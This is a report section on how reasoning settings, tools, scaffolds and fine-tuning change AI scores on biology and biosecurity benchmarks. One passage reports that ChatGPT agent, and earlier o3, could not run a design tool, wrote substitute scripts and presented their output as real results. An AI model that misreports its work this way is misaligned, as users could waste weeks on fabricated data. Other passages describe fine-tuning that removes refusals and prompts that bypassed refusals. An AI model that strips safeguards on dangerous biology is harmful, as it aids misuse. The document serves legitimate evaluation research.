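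In biology, a model's reasoning setting seems to affect scores more than the wording of the prompt. Justen (2025), in *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. The benchmarks included the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, CloningScenarios and the biology questions from WMDP. Asking models to reason step by step did not raise scores substantially compared with asking the question plainly, which Justen had not expected. One likely explanation is that by 2025 many models already wrote out their steps when a question was hard, so the instruction added little. Built-in reasoning usually raised the scores of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

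A prompt can raise scores more when it supplies facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, had models work through science questions, extracted the facts from their reasoning, and gave those facts to other models along with the questions. Ordinary models given the facts scored at least 10% higher than versions of themselves fine-tuned to reason. Facts from a reasoning model helped even when the ordinary model had already learned them, which suggests that models often fail to recall facts they have learned and that longer reasoning helps with recall. But a model had already worked out which facts each question needed, and a novice writing a prompt wouldn't have that list. Biology also made up only part of the test.

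### The same model at different reasoning settings

To isolate the effect of longer reasoning, testers have to run the same weights at several reasoning settings. Li, Liu and colleagues tested six models from 2025 at a low and a high setting. They used OpenAI's own settings for its models. For Google's and Anthropic's models, they allowed 1,024 tokens of reasoning at the low setting and removed the limit at the high one. The table shows the average score on three LAB-Bench tasks: ProtocolQA, SeqQA and CloningScenarios. The last column gives the increase in cost per question, averaged over all ten of the study's benchmarks.

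| Model | Low effort (%) | High effort (%) | Gain (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 7.8 | 4.3 times |
| o4-mini | 59.7 | 63.7 | 4.0 | 5.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 times |
| o3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 64.4 | 2.5 | 11.7 times |
| o3-mini | 56.9 | 59.2 | 2.3 | 7.9 times |

All six models improved. If the setting made no difference, random variation between runs would produce this result about once in 64 experiments. The size of each gain is less certain because the study gives no margins of error for these scores. CloningScenarios has only 33 questions, so one more or one fewer correct answer changes the three-task average by about a point.

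Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) makes a starker comparison, between reasoning switched off and switched on. Besides ProtocolQA and the biology part of WMDP, the lab used BioLP-Bench, a set of 800 laboratory procedures to which its developers had added errors. The model has to find the error that would make the procedure fail and ignore harmless changes.

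| Test | Model | Off (%) | On (%) | Gain (points) | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0 | 73.2 | 10.2 | ±12 |
| ProtocolQA | Qwen-3-32b | 46.3 | 63.0 | 16.7 | ±13 |
| ProtocolQA | Qwen-3-8b | 29.6 | 52.8 | 23.2 | ±13 |
| BioLP-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.0 | 30.3 | 2.3 | ±4 |
| BioLP-Bench | Qwen-3-32b | 15.4 | 18.9 | 3.5 | ±4 |
| BioLP-Bench | Qwen-3-8b | 9.1 | 12.2 | 3.1 | ±3 |
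| WMDP biology | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.3 | 87.1 | 0.8 | ±3 |
| WMDP biology | Qwen-3-32b | 82.9 | 83.4 | 0.5 | ±3 |
| WMDP biology | Qwen-3-8b | 77.0 | 78.6 | 1.6 | ±3 |

Shanghai AI Lab ran each of these tests once per setting and gave no margins of error. The margins in the last column are rough estimates based on the number of questions (108, 800 and 1,273), and they treat the two runs as independent. The true margins are probably narrower because both runs used the same questions.

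ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench both test whether a model can find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure, but reasoning added 10 to 23 points on ProtocolQA and only 2 to 4 on BioLP-Bench. The format may explain part of the difference. ProtocolQA lists possible answers, so a model that reasons for longer can rule out the wrong ones one by one. BioLP-Bench provides no such list, and a person whose experiment has failed doesn't have one either. The tests also differ in their procedures and difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt that a 10-point gain on ProtocolQA would carry over to a real laboratory.

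The two studies found different gains from reasoning for Qwen-3-8b, a small open-weight model. On the three LAB-Bench tasks that Li, Liu and colleagues used, Shanghai AI Lab's scores average 28.7% with reasoning off and 38.1% with it on, while Li, Liu and colleagues got 37.0% and 38.2%. The results differ mainly with reasoning off. Shanghai AI Lab limited those answers to 4,096 tokens, while Li, Liu and colleagues allowed about 64,000, and the two teams used different test software. Whatever the cause, Li, Liu and colleagues got most of Shanghai AI Lab's gain without turning reasoning on. A large gain from one elicitation method can therefore mean that the testers had used another method poorly.

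Shanghai AI Lab also cites ProtocolQA scores of 76.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48.1% for DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that reasoning helps. But the two models have different weights, as do o1 and GPT-4o. SecureBio's comparison on World Class Biology, its test of very rare expert knowledge, has a similar problem. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% (plus or minus 3.8) and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% (plus or minus 0.8) on the questions they didn't refuse, but SecureBio does not say that the two share weights.

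Repeated runs would make small differences between settings easier to detect. SecureBio ran the full Virology Capabilities Test, including questions with images, at least ten times on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and measured a score of 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3. With margins that narrow, a gain of 3 points would be easy to detect, but SecureBio tested that version at only one reasoning setting.

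### Which questions benefit

Longer reasoning helps most when a question involves numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues collected 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. Of these, 93% contained a quantity, compared with 64% of the questions that the researchers classified in the full set. Some of the 1,260 must have been included by luck, because a model whose answers vary will sometimes be right on a second try. But luck can't explain all of them, because high effort also raised GPT-5's score by 12.2 points on these questions, compared with 3.0 on the full set, and the researchers hadn't used GPT-5 to choose them.

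Biology involves a lot of calculation, such as working out a dilution or the length of a DNA fragment. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more on the LAB-Bench tasks than on any of the other nine benchmarks in the study. But a question about why a cell culture died may depend on a fact the model never learned, and reasoning cannot supply it.

Reasoning can also change whether a model answers. Shanghai AI Lab gave models 600 prompts that simulate dangerous biological requests. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusal rate rose from 68% to 96%, while Qwen-3-32b's fell from 32% to 19%. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, changing the reasoning setting could raise or lower a model's score even if what it can work out stays the same.

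### Repeated attempts

A user can also use more compute by asking the same question many times. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one correct answer is about 88%.

Generating many answers helps only someone who can recognise the right one. A user who can't, and who picks at random from 20 answers of which about 2 are right, still succeeds 10% of the time. An imperfect check falls between these two cases. If the user's check accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, it will accept about 1.8 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones on average, so roughly a third of the accepted answers are right. The 2025 laboratory trial provides some evidence on whether novices can make such judgements.

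The 88% figure also depends on how the 10% success rate is spread across questions. A model might have a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, or it might always answer one question in ten correctly and always fail the rest. Both models score 10% on a single attempt, but 20 attempts bring the first to 88% and leave the second at 10%. Real models fall somewhere between the two, so testers have to measure the gain from repeated attempts on the questions they care about.

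Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that some developers already allow for repeated attempts in biology. One reported a "pass@5" score for long virology questions, which counts a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. This measure suits long answers because they are hard to get right by chance. On a four-option question, a model guessing at random would be right at least once in five attempts 76% of the time.

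### Majority voting

Majority voting keeps the most common of many answers, so the user doesn't have to recognise the right one. Another developer on the institute's list used a majority vote of 32 answers for its multiple-choice questions about biological risk.

Voting works when a model's mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. If a model chooses the right answer to a five-option question 40% of the time and each of the four wrong answers 15% of the time, taking the most common of 32 answers raises its accuracy on that question to about 90%.

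Voting can instead lower the score when the model often repeats the same wrong answer. If the model chooses the right answer 40% of the time but one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer wins a vote of 32 only about a quarter of the time. Adding more votes makes the result worse, because the vote shares move closer to the model's underlying probabilities, which favor the wrong answer.

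Attempts are likely to share mistakes because they all come from the same weights, trained on the same text. If published papers repeat a misconception about why a type of cell dies in culture, or routinely leave out a step that practitioners learn by watching others, the model may make the same error in most of its attempts. Voting across attempts is therefore more useful for arithmetic slips than for gaps in practical knowledge, though it can still fail on arithmetic if the model consistently misreads the question.

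### Ceilings, guessing and memorised answers

A test may fail to show a real gain because the model already scores near the maximum. Justen found that scores on WMDP's biology questions and some other benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that some of the questions contain errors. If WMDP's practical ceiling is around 90%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fewer than 4 points left to gain when Shanghai AI Lab turned on its reasoning. Harder tests leave more room for improvement, and Laurent and colleagues found that models scored 26 to 46 points lower on the various parts of LABBench2 than on the original LAB-Bench.

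Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 72% of BioLP-Bench wrong with reasoning off, so a ceiling doesn't explain the small gains on that test. Reasoning corrected only about 3% of those errors, compared with about 28% of the model's errors on ProtocolQA.

Guessing hides part of a gain as well. On a four-option test, a model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

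If longer reasoning raises k from 0.40 to 0.60, the score rises from 55% to 70%, so a 20-point improvement in knowledge adds 15 points to the score.

More guessing can also raise a score without any gain in ability. Some LAB-Bench questions let the model answer that it has insufficient information, which counts as wrong. A model that often picks this option can score below chance, and its score will rise if it guesses more often. This may have happened on DbQA, a LAB-Bench task that requires database lookups. Shanghai AI Lab gave the models it tested no database access, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 15.4% to 26.9% when it could reason. Random guessing among four options would score 25%. Qwen-3-8b fell from 20.2% to 14.8% on the same task. The lab advises caution with these results.

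Memorised answers can hide the benefit of longer reasoning or make it look larger than it is. A model may repeat a memorised answer immediately, so longer reasoning has nothing to add. Or it may recall the answer only after writing about the topic for a while, which the tester will mistake for better problem-solving. Both are plausible for LAB-Bench and WMDP, which have been public since 2024. New, unpublished questions would help to distinguish these effects from a real gain.

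### Which null results could change

The negative results most likely to change with more reasoning are those in which a model scored slightly below an expert baseline on a written test with its reasoning off or set low. Shanghai AI Lab gives expert scores of 79% for ProtocolQA, 79% for SeqQA and 60% for CloningScenarios, an average of 72.7%. In tests by Li, Liu and colleagues, both o3 and GPT-5 scored below that average at low reasoning effort and above it at high effort. A tester who had used only the low setting could have reported that either model fell short of experts. However, the margins are small for both models, and the experts may have worked under different conditions.

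Results further from the expert baseline look less likely to change. Shanghai AI Lab tested three models with reasoning both off and on, and the setting never moved a score across an expert baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed below the experts' 38.4% on BioLP-Bench and their 79% on ProtocolQA, and all three models were above the experts on WMDP either way. The newest models also have fewer below-expert scores to overturn. For example, the pre-release GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test.

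Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. When developers report these written tests at only one reasoning setting, outsiders can't tell how close a negative result was to changing.

Older models that were never trained to reason at length have no setting for longer reasoning, so users can only write better prompts, make repeated attempts or choose the most common answer. Justen's results suggest that asking such a model to think step by step does little to raise its biology scores. Prompts that supply the right facts might help more, but the user has to know which facts to include.

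A higher score on a written test may also fail to answer the question behind a safety assessment. When OpenAI assessed o1-preview in 2024, it concluded that the model could not meaningfully help novices with hands-on laboratory skills. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* questions the evidence for that conclusion, because OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test to study this directly. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Running the written tests again with more reasoning could have shown that the model knew more than OpenAI had measured, but not whether a novice would succeed in the laboratory with its help.

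## How much do tools and agent software add in biology?

Tools can help when a model never learned a fact or can't reliably read through thousands of letters of DNA, problems that longer reasoning doesn't solve. With a code interpreter, the model can process a DNA sequence with a script, as in the earlier example of GC content, instead of reading it letter by letter. It can also look up facts with a search engine, though it still has to find and read the right source.

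A scaffold can let a model try again when an automatic check finds a failure. Suppose a model designs a working pair of primers 60% of the time, and a simulated PCR detects every failure. If the scaffold allows three independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Sequence work suits scaffolds because a computer can check much of it in seconds.

### Searching the literature

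*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) tested PaperQA2, a literature-search agent from the research organisation FutureHouse. A language model turns the question into keywords and retrieves candidate papers. The system ranks passages from those papers, and a model summarises the top-ranked ones and scores their relevance. A model then writes an answer from the top summaries. If the agent has found too little, it can search again or follow the citations of a useful paper.

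Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2, a retrieval system, on LitQA2, the literature part of LAB-Bench. Its 248 multiple-choice questions ask for findings that appear in a paper's body but not its abstract. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% correctly and declined to answer 21.9%. All but one of the retrieval systems in the study outscored the leading models without retrieval. The researchers wrote 101 of the questions after doing most of the engineering, and PaperQA2 did about equally well on those, so they probably hadn't fitted the system to the test.

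Some of the gain came from the agent software, not just from search. The agent could go back and change its keywords, and a version that had to search, gather evidence and answer in a fixed order scored significantly lower. But the most accurate runs averaged only 1.26 searches per question, so one search was usually enough.

The extra steps could also lower accuracy. Compared with using no summaries, accuracy fell when GPT-3.5 Turbo or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote them and rose when GPT-4 Turbo did. A weak model may discard the passage that contains the answer.

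### Sequence software and databases

Later in 2024, *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues) gave models the kind of software that biologists use to plan cloning, including programs that label the parts of a plasmid (a small circular piece of DNA), design primers and simulate the assembly of fragments. The researchers tested the models on new SeqQA questions that had never been online. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with tools than without them on both these questions and LitQA2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, solved only 1% of the SeqQA questions with the same tools before the researchers trained it to use them.

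Tools don't work automatically, partly because they have their own conventions. The cloning software numbered the first letter of a sequence 0, while SeqQA numbers it 1. A model that copied a position straight from the software would be off by one letter, even though the software had worked correctly.

Tools also increased the benefit of majority voting. On SeqQA, voting added more than 20 points for a trained Llama agent and about 10 for a model without tools. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this is because an agent's attempts vary more. With voting, the Claude agent reached 89% on the held-out LitQA2 questions. A tester who tries tools and repeated attempts separately could therefore underestimate how well a model performs with both.

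The most recent large comparison is DeepAutonomy's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026). Bioinfoysis is a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, a researcher that searches papers and databases, a coder that runs scripts, and a reporter that writes the answer. DeepAutonomy tested it on two parts of LABBench2: SeqQA2, which has 400 questions about DNA and protein sequences, and DbQA2, which has 86 questions that require a specific entry in a biological database. The models tested without the scaffold had no tools.

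| Base model | SeqQA2, alone (%) | SeqQA2, with Bioinfoysis (%) | Gain (points) | DbQA2, alone (%) | DbQA2, with Bioinfoysis (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.8 | 75.0 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 37.2 | 29.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.5 | 66.0 | 30.5 | 1.6 | 30.2 | 28.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.8 | 69.3 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31.6 | 68.5 | 36.9 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 19.0 |

DeepAutonomy notes that the last DbQA2 comparison may not use the same version of DeepSeek on both sides, which makes it less reliable than the others.

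These gains are far larger than the 2 to 8 points that a higher reasoning setting added on the older LAB-Bench tasks. But the tests favour tools by design. Laurent and colleagues chose obscure database entries for DbQA2 so that models couldn't answer from memory. A score near zero therefore mostly reflects a lack of tools, as with the original LAB-Bench.

On SeqQA2, Bioinfoysis helped the weaker models most, narrowing the gap between the best and worst model from 33 points to 9. Better tools may therefore raise a weak model's low score more than a strong model's, at least when a program can do most of the task. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which included versions of LitQA and SeqQA with tools, warns that good tools can hide differences between models. This makes tool-assisted tests a poor way to rank models, but a better way to estimate what someone could do with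 one.

The exact figures deserve some caution because DeepAutonomy was testing its own product, and the averages in its report's abstract differ from those in the results table (for the models alone on SeqQA2, 27.8% in the abstract and 41.7% in the table). Its staff also found that some SeqQA2 questions have several valid answers, some of which the automatic grader may reject, and this could lower the scores on both sides of the comparison.

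### How much comes from the scaffold?

The table compares a complete system with a model that has no tools, so it can't show whether most of the gain came from basic tools, such as search and code, or from the planning and memory that Bioinfoysis adds. Laurent and colleagues tested leading models with web search and code execution and found that the benefit varied between models.

DeepAutonomy's results on BixBench, a set of questions about analysing real biological data, give a better idea of what the scaffold contributes. GPT-5.4 scored 79.0% in Bioinfoysis and 73.2% in a general-purpose agent. With 205 questions, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so the specialised scaffold may have added nothing. DeepAutonomy also took the 73.2% score from an earlier published evaluation, which may have used different conditions.

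DeepAutonomy then removed parts of Bioinfoysis while keeping GPT-5.4 as the model. Fixing the plan in advance lowered the score from 79.0% to 72.2%. Removing the memory lowered it to 56.6%, and removing the "skills", a library of written procedures for common analyses, lowered it by 37 points to 42.4%. Removing a component can exaggerate how much it would add to an ordinary agent, because a scaffold built around the component may work badly without it. The general-purpose agent, which has a different design, scored 73.2% with the same model.

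The same comparison includes Biomni Lab, a version of the 2025 general biomedical agent Biomni, which combines a language model with code and biological databases. Biomni Lab scored 52.2% on BixBench, well below the general-purpose GPT-5.4 agent. The systems have different base models as well as different scaffolds, so the result may only mean that newer models are better.

Early tests of such agents were often small. *STELLA* (2025), which describes a self-improving biomedical agent, followed Biomni's method and used 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and one-eighth of two LAB-Bench tasks. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. A test of that size can't reliably detect a modest gain from a new scaffold, and a 10-point gain could easily be luck.

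A score can also rise because tools make a model more willing to answer. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a system that retrieves evidence from life-science sources for other models to use. With it, GPT-5.4's accuracy on SeqQA rose from 52.5% to 63.8%. However, the model also went from answering 85.0% of the questions to answering 98.8%. The share of its answers that were correct rose only from 61.8% to 64.6%. If GPT-5.4 had answered 98.8% of the questions at its old rate of correctness, its accuracy would have been

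0.988 × 61.8% ≈ 61.1%

About 8.5 of the 11.3 points came from answering more often. A tester might have gotten most of that gain by telling the model to guess.

On DbQA, the same system raised the share of correct answers by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-4o but lowered it by 2.8 points for GPT-5.4. The scores without the system come from the full benchmark and those with it from the public four-fifths, so the small drop may not be real. Still, the system's evidence produced no visible gain for the newer model.

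### What developers found in biosecurity tests

Tools and agent software have so far added the most on tests where the answer is in a database or a program can compute it. They have added much less on developers' biosecurity tests, which contain more troubleshooting. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a model based on an early version of o3 and trained to search the web and write long reports. OpenAI tested it with browsing on and off.

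On an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the released model scored 28% with browsing and 27% without, a difference of about one question out of 108. Browsing added 3 points on WMDP's biology questions, where the model was already close to the ceiling, and the two scores on BioLP-Bench differed by 2 points. The largest gain was 4 points, on an unpublished set of questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down.

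The content of the questions helps explain these results. OpenAI and its partners wrote the troubleshooting questions in the tacit-knowledge set so that only people who had tried a procedure would know the answers. If nobody has published the answer, a search engine can't find it. Browsing can still help indirectly, by turning up a similar problem in another paper. OpenAI thinks this happened on 350 unpublished virology questions, where the released model scored 55% with browsing.

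ChatGPT agent has a browser and can run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* describes it as a new model in the same family as o3, so differences between the two reflect new training as well as new tools. A helpful-only version with browsing did no better than earlier models on the 350 virology questions. It did better than those models on the open-ended ProtocolQA but still scored below the median expert's 42%.

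SecureBio compared ChatGPT agent with o3 on questions chosen to show where browsing might matter. The agent failed on 15 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that o3 also usually got wrong. On ten World Class Biology questions that depended on finding particular publications, the agent answered 4 correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. An agent with only o3's 15% chance on each question would get 4 or more right about 5% of the time. SecureBio deliberately picked questions on which o3 did badly, which may exaggerate the difference, but the pattern fits other evidence that browsing helps when the difficulty is finding the right paper.

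OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* placed o3 below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk, but OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High a few months later. The change in classification is weak evidence about the effect of tools alone. OpenAI described the decision as a precaution, and had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It was also responding to a series of small improvements between models.

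### When browsing finds the answer key

A model with a browser may find the test's answers online, which inflates its score just as memorised answers do. OpenAI measured this effect on hacking challenges, many of which have published solutions. On the college-level challenges, OpenAI's deep research model with browsing succeeded in 56.8% of attempts, but only 39% after OpenAI removed the attempts in which it had found hints or solutions. The remaining difference from its score without browsing was within the margin of error.

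Leaked answers may also have changed a comparison with experts in biology. OpenAI first reported that a helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43% on the open-ended ProtocolQA, just above the median expert. It later did more to exclude leaked answers, and the ChatGPT agent card reports a lower score for o3 and places every model below the median expert. Some leakage was likely because the test adapts questions that have been public since 2024. The original one-point lead was also too small to mean much with 108 questions.

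Testers who turn browsing off miss the help a real user would get from it, but if they leave it on with a public test, they may count copied answers as ability. With unpublished questions, testers can leave browsing on without that risk, so the results on the tacit-knowledge and virology sets are more informative than those on WMDP.

### Why a tool gain is not the same as an uplift gain

Even if browsing raises a model's score, it may not make a user much more capable, because people can browse too. If a tool lets the model find something that the internet-only group in an uplift study can also find, the model's score rises by more than the uplift does.

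Suppose a model without browsing correctly answers 50 of the 100 questions on a test. Browsing lets it answer another 20 that depend on published facts it never learned, so the tool gain is 20 points. A novice with only the internet answers 30 questions, including 15 of those 20. If the novice also has the model without browsing, they can use its 50 correct answers and look up the same 15 facts, for a total of 65. With the browsing model, they get 70.

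uplift without browsing = 65 − 30 = 35 points

uplift with browsing = 70 − 30 = 40 points

The 20-point tool gain has added only 5 points of uplift. If the novice could have found only 2 of the 20 facts, the same tool gain would have added 18 points. So how much uplift the tool adds depends on how much of its work people could do themselves. The example also assumes the novice knows when to trust the model and when to look something up. A novice who can't tell would benefit more from a model that does its own searching.

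PaperQA2 did better than leading models without retrieval, but it was no more accurate than people with internet access. Skarlinski and colleagues paid people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in biology or a related field to answer the same questions. The participants had about a week and could use any online tool and their universities' journal subscriptions. They averaged 67.7% accuracy, which was not significantly different from PaperQA2's 66.0%. Counting only the questions each chose to answer, PaperQA2 was right more often, at 85.2% compared with 73.8% for the participants.

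That comparison probably understates what such a system could offer a novice, because someone without training or journal access, working on their own for an afternoon, would find less than a doctoral student does in a week. Experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it could also reduce days of research to minutes. A study that gives both groups plenty of time would miss that benefit, which could matter a great deal to someone who would otherwise give up.

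Sequence software raises the same question. A control group can download free primer-design programs, so in principle it has the same tools as the agent. But a novice may not know these programs exist or how to interpret their output. The agent's tool may add almost nothing for an expert who uses such software every week, but it could add nearly as much for a novice as it adds to the model's own score.

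The distinction also affects how far missing tools can explain a null result. In OpenAI's 2024 study, for example, the model had no tools, but the participants could use the internet to make up for some of what it lacked. A trial could measure the effect of tools directly by giving three groups internet access, with no model for the first group, a model without tools for the second, and the same model with tools for the third. The difference between the second and third groups' results would be the uplift from the tools.

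### Where tools fail

Giving a model a tool can lower its score. In Narayanan and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on school mathematics problems with a calculator than without one. The researchers suspect that the model had rarely seen problems solved through a string of calculator steps with no reasoning between them. The same could happen outside mathematics with any tool that forces a model to work in an unfamiliar way.

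Even the best combination in the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* got almost 63% of the DbQA2 database questions wrong. Some runs timed out while downloading large files or never produced an answer. In others, the agent couldn't reach a specialised database, or it found the right record and read the wrong field. Better engineering could fix many of the timeouts and access problems without any change to the model, so the scores in the table are lower bounds.

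An agent that hides its failure is more troubling for a user. SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to generate protein sequences with a biological design tool. The agent couldn't install or run the tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures. An expert might notice the problem, but a novice could spend weeks on the made-up results and end up worse off than with no tool at all.

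A test can avoid the installation problem by running the tool for the model. OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind 5.5 on a protein-design task in which the model receives structure predictions from design software and must identify which proteins will bind. This measures whether the model can interpret the software's output, not whether it can produce that output itself. A skilled user could run the software and give the model the results, so the test is more relevant to expert users than to novices.

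A product's use of its tools can also change during a test. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent on two private sets of biology questions, the product stopped running long series of searches and calculations and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores fell below o3's. If SecureBio had looked only at the final scores, it might have concluded that the tools were useless on those questions, when the agent had hardly used them.

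### Where the work is physical

None of these tools can pipette a liquid or detect that a culture looks wrong. OpenAI asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They rated its answers about as highly as a subject expert's, but it did less well when it had to carry out tasks on a computer, partly because of technical faults and incomplete responses.

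The specialists expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to benefit most, because they already have laboratory experience and can judge the advice. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement. The agent also got some details wrong, and the specialists estimated that such errors could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. These are the opinions of seven people after a few hours, and the exercise involved no laboratory work. But they suggest that better tools would first speed up a novice's reading and planning, and would do much less to reduce mistakes in hands-on laboratory work.

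## How much does fine-tuning after release add in biology?

Fine-tuning can raise a biology score in two ways. It can stop a model from refusing, so that the model gives answers it could already have given. It can also add skill, so that the model gets right what it used to get wrong. A single test score mixes the two effects, because many tests give a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer. Testers who have a helpful-only version of the model can separate them:

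gain from ending refusals = helpful-only score − released model's score

gain in skill = fully tuned score − helpful-only score

In a hypothetical example, a released model scores 10% on a set of questions about dangerous biology because it refuses most of them. A helpful-only version scores 45%, and 50% after further training in biology. Compared with that final score, testing only the released model would underestimate capability by 40 percentage points, and testing the helpful-only version would underestimate it by 5. A null result from a helpful-only model therefore already accounts for refusals, and it understates what fine-tuning could achieve only by the amount of skill that fine-tuning adds.

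Removing a model's refusals adds less if the model seldom refuses. *BioTIER* (2026) scored 52 models on whether they refuse biology requests they should refuse. GPT-5 scored 73.4%. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 47.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 5.6%, the lowest of all. Removing refusals from DeepSeek-V3.1 would add very little, since it already answers almost all such requests.

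### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous the larger model could become if someone deliberately trained it for harm (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which tells outsiders little about misuse because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The OpenAI researchers wanted to compare the harmful version with models that people could already use, and to measure how much capability stronger elicitation would add.

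OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had engineering skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist material and millions of dollars for computing. They then did what such an attacker might do, using the reinforcement learning tools that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They rewarded one version of the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while its general science scores held up. They trained another version the same way, and also on web browsing and biology. OpenAI released neither version.

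The table compares the fully tuned model with human experts and a helpful-only version of o3 on four internal tests. The expert scores come from the paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Tuned model against experts | Tuned model against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
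| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Below | 1 point above |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | The fault in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median expert) | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | The fault in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below | Below |

The largest change was on Gryphon Free Response. The released model scored 0% because it refused every question, and the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert score. Much of that rise must come from ending refusals, because other open-weight models did about as well on this test without extra training once the researchers used prompts that got around their refusals.

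The other three tests drew few refusals, so ending refusals could add little there. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to the end of refusals and to the browsing tool, which leaves a smaller share for the training in biology itself. They make this point to explain why similar training hardly improved the model at hacking, where it had never refused and browsing helped little.

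The gain from browsing is also hard to credit to fine-tuning, because the released gpt-oss could already use a browser and the extra training made it better at doing so. Testers would have captured some of this gain by switching the browser on, without any training. It is also unclear how large the gain should be. Wallace and colleagues say OpenAI's earlier work showed that browsing helped substantially on biology tests, but in the deep research comparisons described above, switching it on added at most 4 points.

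Early in the project, the model was furthest behind experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, so the researchers gave it extra training on that skill. Training helped this skill least, and the model still fell far short of experts. The researchers also tried majority voting on the tacit-knowledge questions, but it did not improve the score.

These results suggest that the skill part of the elicitation gap was small for gpt-oss. One likely reason is that OpenAI had already trained the model extensively before release, which is why Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change in its general ability. A less extensively trained model can gain much more, as the small Llama model did when Narayanan and colleagues trained it to use tools.

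### How much weight the comparison with o3 can bear

The tuned model's only win over o3, a one-point lead on Tacit Knowledge, is best read as a tie because it disappears in a nearly identical version of the model. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the version that OpenAI released, and there o3 scores higher on Tacit Knowledge as well.

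SecureBio ran four more tests on the tuned gpt-oss and found it about equal to o3 on average. Two of the tests were small, with 101 questions on virology and 70 on very rare expert knowledge. A score of 50% on 70 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points, so either model could still be better than the other. SecureBio also gave the models longer design tasks and questioned them by hand. According to the model card, it judged the tuned gpt-oss to be less reliable than o3 overall and to give less deep answers.

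Being slightly worse than o3 is only limited reassurance, because OpenAI had placed o3 not far below its High threshold for biology. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI, points out that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations and missed only on ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High therefore depended heavily on its troubleshooting performance.

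METR pressed OpenAI on this test in particular. OpenAI responded by adding more troubleshooting practice, checking that the model never refused a ProtocolQA question, and building TroubleshootingBench from procedures that experts had used themselves and that cannot be found online. The tuned model also scored below the experts on the new test, so leaked answers or hidden refusals are unlikely to explain the result. However, the comparison with experts used only 52 questions, which gives a score near 30% a margin of error of about 12 points.

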